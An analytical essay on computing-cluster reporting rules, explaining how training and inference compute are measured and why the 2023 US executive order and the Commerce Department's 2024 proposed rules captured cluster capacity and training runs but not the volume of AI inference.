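# Computing-Cluster Reporting Rules and the Accounting of AI Inference

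## Training, inference and why governments count computing power

Computing-cluster reporting rules are adopted or proposed government requirements that companies disclose the large groups of AI chips they own or run. They are among several kinds of rules that use computing power, or "compute", to oversee artificial intelligence. Most of these rules concern the size of a cluster or the amount of computation used in training, the process by which a model learns from data. They seldom concern inference, the computation by which a trained model answers questions, writes code or does other work. An inference-use accounting would be a regular record of how much inference took place, on which models, by whom and for what broad purpose.

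### Operations and tokens

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. The invented model has 100 billion active parameters. The word "active" matters because many current models hold more parameters than they use for any one piece of text, and only the ones in use cost arithmetic. Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, which are often pieces of words. The model writes one token at a time. For each token the chips multiply every active parameter by another number and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. (An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step.) So a token costs about

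2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10¹¹ operations,

and an answer of 1,000 tokens costs about 2 × 10¹⁴.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives both this rule and its counterpart for training. Training adds a backward calculation, which determines how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Training the invented model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

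Dividing one rule by the other shows that, whatever the model's size, the total computation used for inference overtakes that used for training once the model has processed three tokens in service for every token it was trained on. The invented model would reach that point at 30 trillion tokens, or after 100 days with a hundred million users at 3,000 tokens each per day.

The two-operations rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each new token to the ones before it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put the extra cost per token at roughly 2 × (number of layers) × (width of the attention output) × (length of the text so far). Give the invented model 100 layers and a width of 10,000. After 1,000 tokens of text, attention adds 2 × 10⁹ operations per token, or one percent. At 100,000 tokens it doubles the cost, and at a million tokens attention costs ten times as much as everything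 the simple rule counts. (Many newer designs trim this, so the figures are for a plain model.)

Inputs of that length used to be rare. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long, many-step agent sessions now dominate commercial inference traffic, and their benchmark for such work runs to a million tokens of context. Operators also store the intermediate results for text that a model has already processed, and more than 95 percent of lookups in that store succeed in the AgentX workload. An agent can therefore send the same long file to the model twenty times without the model processing it in full each time. Multiplying tokens by 2 × 10¹¹ will thus undercount some agent work and overcount other parts of it.

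### Chips, clusters and utilization

The number of operations measures an amount of computing, which a law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares to the distance a car has traveled. Operations per second measure speed. The usual reference point for speed is Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a theoretical maximum, or capacity, of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this figure as its unit in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s has a capacity of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

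Real jobs use only part of this, a share called utilization. At 40 percent utilization, the 10,000-chip cluster would finish training the invented model in just under nine days. It would use about 2.1 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip assigned to a job for one hour.

Utilization in inference can be far lower, because the speed of fetching parameters from memory limits how fast the chips can work. At one byte each, the active parameters fill 100 gigabytes, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100, so even one copy of the model needs two chips. The chips must fetch all those parameters to write each token. Two H100s can fetch about 6.7 terabytes a second, so a lone user would get at most 67 tokens a second, and the chips would do about a third of one percent of the arithmetic they are capable of. Operators recover much of the loss by batching, or running many users' requests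 in step so that one fetch serves them all. Batch size depends on how much memory the users' stored text takes up and how long people will wait.

Chip-hours are therefore a poor guide to output. In one hour, an H100 can perform at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough for the invented model to produce 36 million tokens. At 10 percent utilization it would produce 3.6 million tokens, and at 1 percent, 360,000.

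Operations per second has the same weakness as a measure of chips' capacity for inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li also compares hardware on memory and communication between chips. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this broader index, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A government that tracked only operations per second would have missed much of the growth.

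### Why governments count computing power

Governments want to know which AI systems might be dangerous, but they cannot measure danger directly, so they use computing power ("compute") as a proxy. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and more capable models can do more harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists further advantages. Compute is essential to training. Officials can state an amount of it in a rule, and companies can calculate how much they use. Developers can estimate it before a training run starts, and others can verify it afterwards. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities, small firms and individual researchers.

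Spending on compute has grown a good deal since those arguments first circulated. Compute is the largest operating cost of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

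Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A regulator could reach most of it by contacting those five companies. But other companies often use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they depend on, and a regulator may learn little from the owners about what the tenants do with them.

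Early rules focused on training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set the first training-compute threshold, a number of operations above which a legal duty applies. This focus made sense because training gives a model its basic abilities, and governments can require a developer who must report a run in advance to test the model before anyone uses it. Training is also easier to regulate than inference. A training run takes place over a limited period, usually inside one supercomputer and under one developer's control, and its operations add up to a single total. Inference is spread over millions of requests, which can each run on separate machines.

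The 1,000-token answer above takes only about one thirty-billionth of the computation that trained the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses the term "inference compute" only for the operations in a single inference. The article notes that aggregate inference compute, the total over all requests in a period, can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for widely used systems. Some of the reasons for counting training compute also apply to this total: it is quantifiable, it is costly, and much of it runs on the hardware of a few owners. However, it cannot be known in advance, because it depends on demand.

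There is also no agreed standard for measuring the training number, according to the same article. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. Generating that text is inference, so at least one law already counts some inference as training.

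### What a figure for inference would tell

The simplest use of such a figure is to put an upper limit on how many AI copies can work at once and how fast. An AI copy is one running instance of a model with its own task. If the 10,000-chip cluster runs the invented model at 10 percent utilization, it produces about 10 million tokens a second. That is enough for 200,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each, or 20,000 writing 500. The number of copies multiplied by their speed stays roughly fixed, although in practice total output falls at higher speeds, because faster service means smaller batches and lower utilization.

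Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, make this calculation for the whole world. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so they estimate the number of chips from projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027. They then multiply it by the number of agents that one chip can run concurrently. They estimate that these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents with today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

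These figures are upper limits on how many AI workers the chips could support if they ran agents, and Li and Bye say they are unsure that demand will reach them. The spread seems to me more useful for designing an accounting system, because the count varies by a factor of more than ten depending on the model, so counting chips cannot establish how many AI workers there are.

The second use is internal inference, which is inference for the developer's own work, such as coding and research. It has no outside customers and earns no revenue, so little evidence of it becomes public. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Internal inference could also be a modest part of a company's budget and still amount to a great deal of labor. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, a leading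 company at the end of 2027 uses 6 percent of its compute to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency, and no one has measured anything like it. But the same reasoning applies with smaller numbers, and a reporting rule that covered only a company's largest uses of compute would miss the 6 percent.

Longer inference can also make a given model more capable, which is a further reason to want the figure.

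### How AI companies divide their computation

Public estimates of the split between training and inference start from financial figures, and they separate research and development (R&D) from serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025 and that R&D had a larger share in 2024.

Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute budget on R&D. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. It estimates that inference cost about $2.7 billion, based on a gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. That puts the split at 60 percent for R&D and 40 percent for inference. Using the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's $8.9 billion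 in compute costs in the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

These shares are compatible with the statement by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues that inference often substantially outweighs training for leading models. Over its lifetime, one model's inference can use many times the computation that trained it, even while its developer spends most of each year's budget on experiments and on the next models.

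"R&D" also covers much more than training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Some of that work is technically inference, because models generate tokens when they write synthetic data or code for the company's engineers. The share of compute used to serve customers is therefore a lower bound on the share used for inference, and the published figures don't show how much higher the true share is.

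The estimate is also uncertain because AI companies' figures may differ in whether they include the computing power other firms use to serve their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks the capacity used for this may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI's totals probably omit it. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute when Amazon or Google serves its models, so this use appears in its costs.

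## What the 2023 United States order and its proposed rules asked companies to report

Outside estimates leave the amount of inference uncertain, but a government can compel companies to disclose what researchers can only guess. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set out to use that power over AI computing. Section 4.2 contains three reporting duties. Developers of very capable models had to report on their training and safety tests, holders of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters, and cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models. The order left the Commerce Department to impose these duties, and the department responded in 2024 with a survey and two proposed rules.

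### What the order asked about a cluster

Section 4.2(a)(ii) of the White House order required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed "a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report that fact, including the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The word "including" allowed the Commerce Department to add items, but the order lists no others.

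Computing power here means capacity, so an owner's truthful answers would have looked the same for a cluster that trained a new model day and night, one that served chatbot users and one that stood idle.

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping people make weapons. Developers had to report their activities in training, developing or producing such models and how they protected that work. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights (the parameters), and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make it misbehave. The requirement about weights is the closest to inference, because whoever holds the weights can run the model. The government would have learned who could run a model, but not how much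 anyone ran it.

Section 4.2(b)(ii) set the threshold for reporting computing clusters until the Secretary of Commerce chose another. Companies had to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, were connected directly or through one another by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI". That capacity is equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips at the 8-bit speed given earlier.

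The words "for training AI" can be read in two ways. They may describe a speed, since chips run faster or slower depending on the number format, and some formats suit training better than others. An owner would then have to report a cluster that only served users, because its chips could have trained a model at the stated speed. The words may instead describe a purpose, in which case an owner could leave out a cluster used only for inference. The speed reading fits the grammar better, since the words qualify a theoretical maximum, which doesn't depend on how the chip is used. But the order does not define the phrase, so the owner of an inference cluster would have had an argument for not reporting it.

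The order set the reporting threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It set no threshold for inference. A developer whose model crossed the training threshold had the same duties regardless of how many users the model later served.

### The survey of January 2024

The department first issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. According to its later notice in the Federal Register (2024), it surveyed companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. A company that owned a large cluster but built no models would not have fit that description, although the order also required such companies to report their clusters. The gap may have been small in practice, because several of the largest owners of AI chips also develop models.

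A letter from SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, gives some idea of the questions. SIIA advises the department on how to revise the survey, and the items it discusses are benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment. None of these is about how much a model runs. The Defense Production Act, under which the department collected the answers, keeps them confidential, so the public cannot see anything companies may have told the department about inference.

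### A new definition of a cluster

On September 11, 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have turned the one-time survey into regular reporting. The proposal kept the order's figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but changed most of the conditions attached to it.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A single data center | No condition |
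| Network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Theoretical maximum | 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI" | More than 10²⁰ operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity" |
| Event that triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster |
| Timing | "Any such acquisition, development, or possession" | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |

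Under the order, a company could have split its machines between two neighboring buildings and argued that neither held a reportable cluster. The Federal Register text closed this gap by dropping the single-site condition, so the machines would count together if a fast enough network joined them. The text still refers to "data center networking", however, and does not specify whether a link between two cities would qualify.

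The rule's faster network requirement, by contrast, narrows its coverage. A cluster joined at 200 gigabits per second would meet the order's definition but not the rule's. This matters more for inference than for training. In a large training run, the chips must keep exchanging results across the whole cluster, so the network has to be fast. One copy of the invented model needs only two chips, and separate copies don't need to communicate. Larger models need fast links within a bigger group of chips, but the groups can still work independently. An operator could therefore build a very large inference fleet on a network too slow to meet the rule's definition.

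The rule measures computing speed "without sparsity", which means it uses the lower of the two speeds advertised for some chips. The higher speed applies when enough of the numbers are zeros for the chip to skip part of the arithmetic. The rule also follows the usual convention of counting a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations. These details would have made reports of capacity easier to compare, but they would not have shown what the chips were doing.

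### Buying a cluster and running one

The change from "possess" to "coming into possession" determines whether a company has anything to report once a cluster is running. The Federal Register text requires a notice when a company engages in an "applicable activity" or plans to do so within six months. The two applicable activities are conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large enough cluster, so operating a cluster does not by itself require a notice.

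Under the rule, a company that acquired such a cluster in the first quarter of 2025 would have had to notify the department by April 15 and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. If it bought no further cluster and began no large training run, it would have sent a short statement saying so for each of the next seven quarters, the last due on January 15, 2027. After that it would have sent nothing until it had a new activity to report. The company could have moved the entire cluster from training to inference during those two years without making any of its statements inaccurate.

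The preamble to the department's rule suggests a broader duty. Like the order, it uses the word "possess", and it describes companies filing every quarter for as long as they meet the requirements, with any "additions, updates, or changes" since the last report. On that description, a company that had already told the department how it used a cluster might have had to report a change of use, which the rule's own wording would not clearly have required.

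CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) call the rule unclear about a model or cluster that a company has already reported and that "remains in operation". If nothing else had changed, the association wanted companies to be able to affirm that the model or cluster was still operating, without filing a detailed report. SIIA, another industry group, asked whether companies would have to keep reporting clusters "in continuous use".

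CCIA's request is reasonable from the companies' side, because a cluster's location and capacity may not change for years. But most inference runs on clusters in continuous use, and the amount of inference can change a great deal while the hardware stays the same. If the department had adopted the suggestion and changed nothing else, it would have learned only that a long-running inference cluster was still operating.

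### The questions the department could have added

Under the rule, a company would first have sent an email identifying its applicable activities, then given details in answers to the department's questions. The Federal Register text lists four topics for those questions. Three repeat the order's items on training activities, model weights and red-team results. The fourth is other information about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

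The four topics include neither clusters nor inference. The omission of clusters is odd, since the rule obliged companies to report them, and the department presumably meant to ask for their location and capacity, as the order required. The questions had to address the four topics but "may not be limited to" them, so the department could also have asked how much inference a company ran, on which models and for whom.

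Some internal inference may even have come under the first topic, which covers activities "related to training, developing, or producing" a model. A developer that has AI copies write code for its next model is engaged in such an activity. But a record of inference that can be compared over time needs the same question at regular intervals, and the department could have changed its questions from one quarter to the next and might have sent none to companies with no new applicable activity.

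The department's reasons for the rule help explain its emphasis on building models. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge, announced the rule, it cited safety, reliability, resistance to cyberattacks and the risk of misuse by adversaries. In the Federal Register notice, the bureau also said that defense manufacturers will need dual-use foundation models, so the government wanted to know how many American companies were developing them, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. The same reasoning could support a question about inference, though the notice does not mention this. A manufacturer that builds a model into its products needs chips to run it on, and in an emergency the government might want to know how much of the country's computing capacity was already in use for other work.

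The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, came closest to asking for an account of inference. It urged the department to add a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. Its suggested questions cover the types and numbers of chips, the connections between them and the power each cluster uses. They also cover the proportions of a cluster used for training, inference and work other than AI. MIRI notes that cloud providers would have to find out what their customers were doing.

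MIRI argued in part that inference can raise a model's capability. It cited o1, an OpenAI model released the month before, which performed better when it used more computation to answer. Two models with the same training compute could therefore pose different risks, yet both would fall on the same side of a threshold that counts only training. MIRI still considered training compute the best available measure and wanted the department to keep using it.

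The proposed question would have improved on the order's three facts. The answers would not have been enough to calculate the amount of inference, because a share of a cluster's time has to be combined with utilization, which varies widely. They also would not have identified the models or the purposes. MIRI had a separate question on internal inference, which asked developers to describe how they use AI models to speed up their own research but did not specify any quantity.

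*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) sets out the Future of Life Institute's case for a registry of chips. The institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wanted data centers to report how many of each chip model they had and their total computing power, with regular updates. Chip makers would report large sales, and developers would report which hardware they had used for covered training runs. Comparing these reports would make it harder to hide a cluster.

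A registry of this kind would mainly improve knowledge of capacity. It touches on inference at one point, where Chaudhry proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of large domestic customers and obtain "a description of the intended use". A customer could write "inference" there, and the registry would then hold the purpose stated at sign-up, which might be quite out of date a year later. Chaudhry also suggests that future chips could carry mechanisms to verify their location and usage, but presents this as a standard still to be developed.

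Every added question would have taken companies more time, and the trade associations already considered the rule too burdensome. The department expected up to 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated a total of 5,000 hours of work a year. CCIA and SIIA both calculated that this came to about 333 hours per company and called it far too low, though neither gave its own estimate. They asked for reports once or twice a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions, and SIIA warned that too much data could make the collection less useful to the department.

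MIRI supported the quarterly schedule and asked for prompt notice of large unplanned training runs. It added that the department might have to shorten the interval if inference compute began to produce large gains in capability, because the length of a training run might then no longer be the right guide to how often companies should report.

### Cloud customers who train models and cloud customers who run them

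Companies can rent chips instead of owning them. The order's third duty covered some of this use through providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), cloud rental in which customers run their own software. Section 4.2(c) of the White House order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American IaaS providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted if it required more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster of the size described above.

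The resulting proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), appeared on January 29. It combines an identity check on all foreign account holders with a report on those who train large models. The identity check comes from Executive Order 13984, signed by President Trump in January 2021, which called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers so that investigators could trace hackers who rent American servers. The two parts of the proposal treat inference very differently.

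Suppose a foreign company rents 1,000 H100 chips from an American provider and runs the invented model on them. Before opening the account, the provider would have to obtain the company's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and beneficial owners. It would also have to record the IP addresses used to access the account and the time of each access. It would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

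The provider would have to record who the customer was, but not what it did with the chips, how many it used, for how long or for which model. The government would not routinely receive the customer's name, and the records were mainly for investigators who requested them. Each year, the provider would send the department a description of its identity-checking program, its number of customers and some details about accounts it had failed to verify.

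If the same company trained a large enough model, the provider would have to file a report within 15 days. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the model weights and list any thefts or similar incidents in the previous four years. An inference account would need many of these fields, but the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal requires them only for the training run and has no later report on the customer's use of the model.

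The operative section covers only transactions that result or "could result in the training" of a large model, and its four examples all concern training. One sentence in the department's explanation could be read more broadly, because it describes a violation as failing to report a transaction that might lead to a customer "obtaining or using" such a model. A customer who only ran a model would still have had good grounds to think that the reporting duty did not apply.

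A foreign customer who pays to send requests to a hosted model, which an AI company runs, would probably leave no record under this rule. The rule defines an IaaS product as one on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", and a hosted model is predefined software. BSA (2024), an association of business software companies, read the definition the same way. It asked the department to state explicitly that the rule excluded platform and software services, in which the provider supplies the tools or the finished application. It argued that reports on predefined software would have limited value because criminals have little use for it. That argument is weaker for a hosted AI model, which can write code for an attacker without the attacker installing anything.

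The boundary of IaaS was not entirely clear. *Wilson Sonsini's First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the department also counted proxy services and domain-name lookup as IaaS. Customers use those services for fixed tasks and cannot run their own software on them. If the rule covered such services, some providers of hosted models might have had reason to worry that it covered theirs too. Even so, they would have had to check customers' identities but not record how many tokens each customer bought.

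The proposed rule also did not apply to accounts whose holders and beneficial owners were all American. An American AI company could therefore have rented a cluster and served millions of foreign users from it without the company or its users appearing in any report under the rule. The proposal also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and it could not apply to foreign providers.

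BSA preferred a rule that required reports starting at a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. It conceded that such a rule might catch too much, because providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers use large amounts of compute for. A provider could therefore have mistakenly reported a very large inference customer as a trainer. Few customers would have been large enough for this to happen. The hypothetical model would have to process 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would take more than four years with a hundred million users at 3,000 tokens each per day.

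The proposals from the two nonprofits also depend on what providers can see. In asking about shares, MIRI assumes that a provider can learn how its customers use a cluster, and Chaudhry expects data centers to notice spikes in use that suggest large-scale training. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. But according to BSA, contracts and some local laws restrict what it may look at inside a customer's system, so it may have to rely on the customer for information about how the chips are used.

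BSA also objected that both parts of the training report appeared to violate the Stored Communications Act. The act prohibits cloud companies from giving the government records about their customers, except through a subpoena, court order or warrant or under narrow exceptions. The same objection would apply to a cloud provider's inference report, which would also consist of information about a customer.

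BSA proposed that foreign customers report directly to the government, with providers only checking that they had done so. This would give the duty to the customers, who know what the chips are doing, but it would also make the government rely on reports from the people it wanted to watch. The act also permits disclosure with consent, which a provider might be able to write into its contracts. The letter does not discuss this option.

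### Why the cloud rule monitored training

The most direct challenge to the focus on training came from Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that the department had not explained why monitoring a large model's training was more important than monitoring its deployment. The stated danger was cyberattacks, and the harm from a model depends largely on how people use it, which nobody knows until the model is running. An attacker also does not need to train anything. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, a model Meta released for anyone to download, and a report on training runs would not have revealed this use.

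Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that the department might target misuse more precisely by identifying where customers deployed dual-use models on cloud platforms, if that was technically feasible. They said that if the department kept its focus on training, it should explain the connection between training and cyberattacks in more detail.

The CSET objection seems right, given that the rule's purpose was to stop foreign attackers. The department could have answered that a training report gives warning before anyone can misuse the model, but that answer applies only to new models, and attackers could use old ones.

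This does not mean that the department should have counted inference. Identifying a deployment means learning which customer runs which model. An attacker may need only a modest number of tokens, so a customer's total inference would be a poor sign of malicious use. The total matters more for questions outside this rule's purpose, such as how much work AI copies are doing inside a company.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also advised the department to proceed with the identity checks but delay the AI reports until allied governments had agreed to require similar ones. Otherwise, they warned, foreign developers might move to providers outside the United States, and allies might resent having their companies' models reported to Washington. They also warned that a developer could divide its computation among several cloud companies so that no single one saw enough to report. Inference would be even easier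 to divide in this way.

### What became of the order and the rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending its instruction to collect reports on clusters and training. The department had already completed its survey, so the government obtained at least one round of answers from developers.

Both proposed rules appear to be dormant, but their formal status is uncertain. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, described the September 2024 rule as not finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November of that year. For the cloud proposal, the entry on frtracker.app, an automated tracker, shows no matching final rule (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Automated trackers can miss documents, and even if there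 is no final rule, the department may have either withdrawn the proposal or stopped work on it.

They also lost different amounts of legal support when the order was revoked. The cluster rule rested on both the order and the Defense Production Act, which, according to the Federal Register notice, lets the government require information for studies of the country's industrial base. As long as Congress keeps that act in force, a president could direct the department to survey companies again, and the survey could include questions about inference.

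The cloud proposal cites Executive Order 13984, from 2021, as the authority for its regulations. It does not cite Order 14110, from 2023, as authority, although its explanation traces the training report to that order. Revoking the 2023 order did not by itself revoke the 2021 order, so the identity checks kept their original basis, but the training report lost the order that had called for it. Neither proposal by itself requires a company to report a cluster, a training run or a foreign customer, because a proposed rule is not binding until the department issues it in final form.

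## How much inference one cluster report leaves undetermined

Suppose the Commerce Department had finalized its 2024 rule and a company had then reported one new cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, the figure above which the rule covered clusters. An official estimating how much inference the company ran would have had to assume almost everything else. The hypothetical model from earlier, with 100 billion active parameters and 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, shows how much the estimate depends on those assumptions.

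### From operations per second to chips

The official would not even know the number of chips. A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. With fewer bits, it can handle more numbers at once but rounds each one more coarsely. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

Nvidia's published speeds are easy to misread. A footnote in an early H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) states that the starred speeds assume sparsity and that the chip runs half as fast without it. A more exact version lists starred speeds of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The proposed rule excluded sparsity, so the relevant speeds are about 990 trillion and 1,979 trillion. Because 1,979 trillion is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it, anyone who takes the figure from the wrong row will miscount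 the chips by a factor of two.

Newer chips are much faster. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data on individual sites, lists 12,750 of Nvidia's B300 chips as equal to 32,239 H100s, which implies about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each B300. For the still newer Rubin chip, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference, both with 4-bit numbers.

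| Chip and precision | Trillion operations per second | Chips needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| B300, 8-bit | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Rubin, 4-bit training | 35,000 | 2,900 |
| Rubin, 4-bit inference | 50,000 | 2,000 |

The same reported capacity could therefore mean a hundred thousand chips or about forty racks of them.

Neither the order nor the proposed rule specifies a precision. The order's definitions (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023) cover any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers or integers of any length. The phrase "for AI training" limits the choice to formats that developers train in, but those formats change, and Nvidia now quotes a training speed at 4 bits. The owner of 60,000 H100s would have to report if capacity were measured at 8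 bits (1.2 × 10²⁰), but not if it were measured at 16 bits (5.9 × 10¹⁹).

The choice of number format matters more for inference than for training. Training adds up many tiny adjustments, which coarse rounding can erase. A finished model's parameters stay fixed, so operators can often round them to 8 or 4 bits with little loss of quality. The number of operations per token stays the same, but the chips perform more of them per second. A cluster of 101,000 H100s that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits can therefore run inference at up to 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits.

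The gap is wider on a Rubin chip, whose 8-bit training speed is about 17,000 trillion operations per second, a third of its advertised 4-bit inference speed. The inference figure seems to rely on a form of sparsity, so part of the gap may disappear in practice. Owners who report their chips' training speed will tend to understate how much inference the chips can do.

### From chips to AI copies

Take the 16-bit reading, with 101,000 H100s. Getting from there to AI copies requires four more assumptions: the whole cluster does inference, it runs only the invented model, its utilization is 10 percent, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. The cluster's output is then

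10²⁰ × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁷ tokens per second.

That is about 500 tokens per second per chip, and enough to run a million copies. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as about 4 million full-time employees.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| What the cluster does | Tokens per second | AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 0 | 0 |
| Inference at 1% utilization | 5 × 10⁶ | 100,000 |
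| Inference at 10% utilization | 5 × 10⁷ | 1 million |
| Inference at 30% utilization | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 3 million |
| 10% utilization, model with 1 trillion active parameters | 5 × 10⁶ | 100,000 |
| 10% utilization, model with 10 billion active parameters | 5 × 10⁸ | 10 million |

The owner would send the department the same report in every case. The official also could not tell whether the copies were answering customers' questions or doing the company's own research.

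The 10 percent utilization figure is an unmeasured assumption, but a calculation for a single server shows why the true figure could vary so widely. At 10 percent utilization, a server with eight H100s writes about 4,000 tokens a second, enough for 80 copies at 50 tokens a second each. It therefore has 20 milliseconds to write one token for every copy, and in that time its chips can fetch about 536 gigabytes from memory. Reading the model's parameters at 16 bits uses 200 gigabytes of that, leaving 336 gigabytes, or 4.2 gigabytes for each copy's stored text.

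A plain model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 stores about 4 megabytes for each token of text. So the server can reach 10 percent utilization only if each copy is working with about 1,000 tokens, enough for a short chat. With an agent that consults 100,000 tokens, the server could run only one copy, at about 0.1 percent utilization. If a newer design cut the storage per token to a twentieth, the server could run about 17 such agents, at 2 percent.

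Utilization can also be much higher than 10 percent when a model processes input, because it can fetch the parameters once and use them for many tokens together. A cluster that summarizes long documents may therefore do far more arithmetic per chip than one that writes long answers. To choose a utilization figure, the official would need to know what kind of work the cluster did, how long the texts were and how the model stored them.

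### The rest of the year

The proposed rule also required notice of large training runs. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations on this cluster takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A notice of that run would have accounted for those days but not for the other eleven months of the year.

If the cluster ran inference for those months at 10 percent utilization, it would process about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That would take 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times as many as the training run. But the owner could have used the cluster for experiments or smaller training runs, or rented the chips to someone else.

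The absence of a training notice would be no more informative. The cluster could complete twelve training runs in a year, each just under 10²⁶ operations, and the owner would not have to report any of them. An official who inferred from the lack of notices that the cluster was serving users could be entirely wrong.

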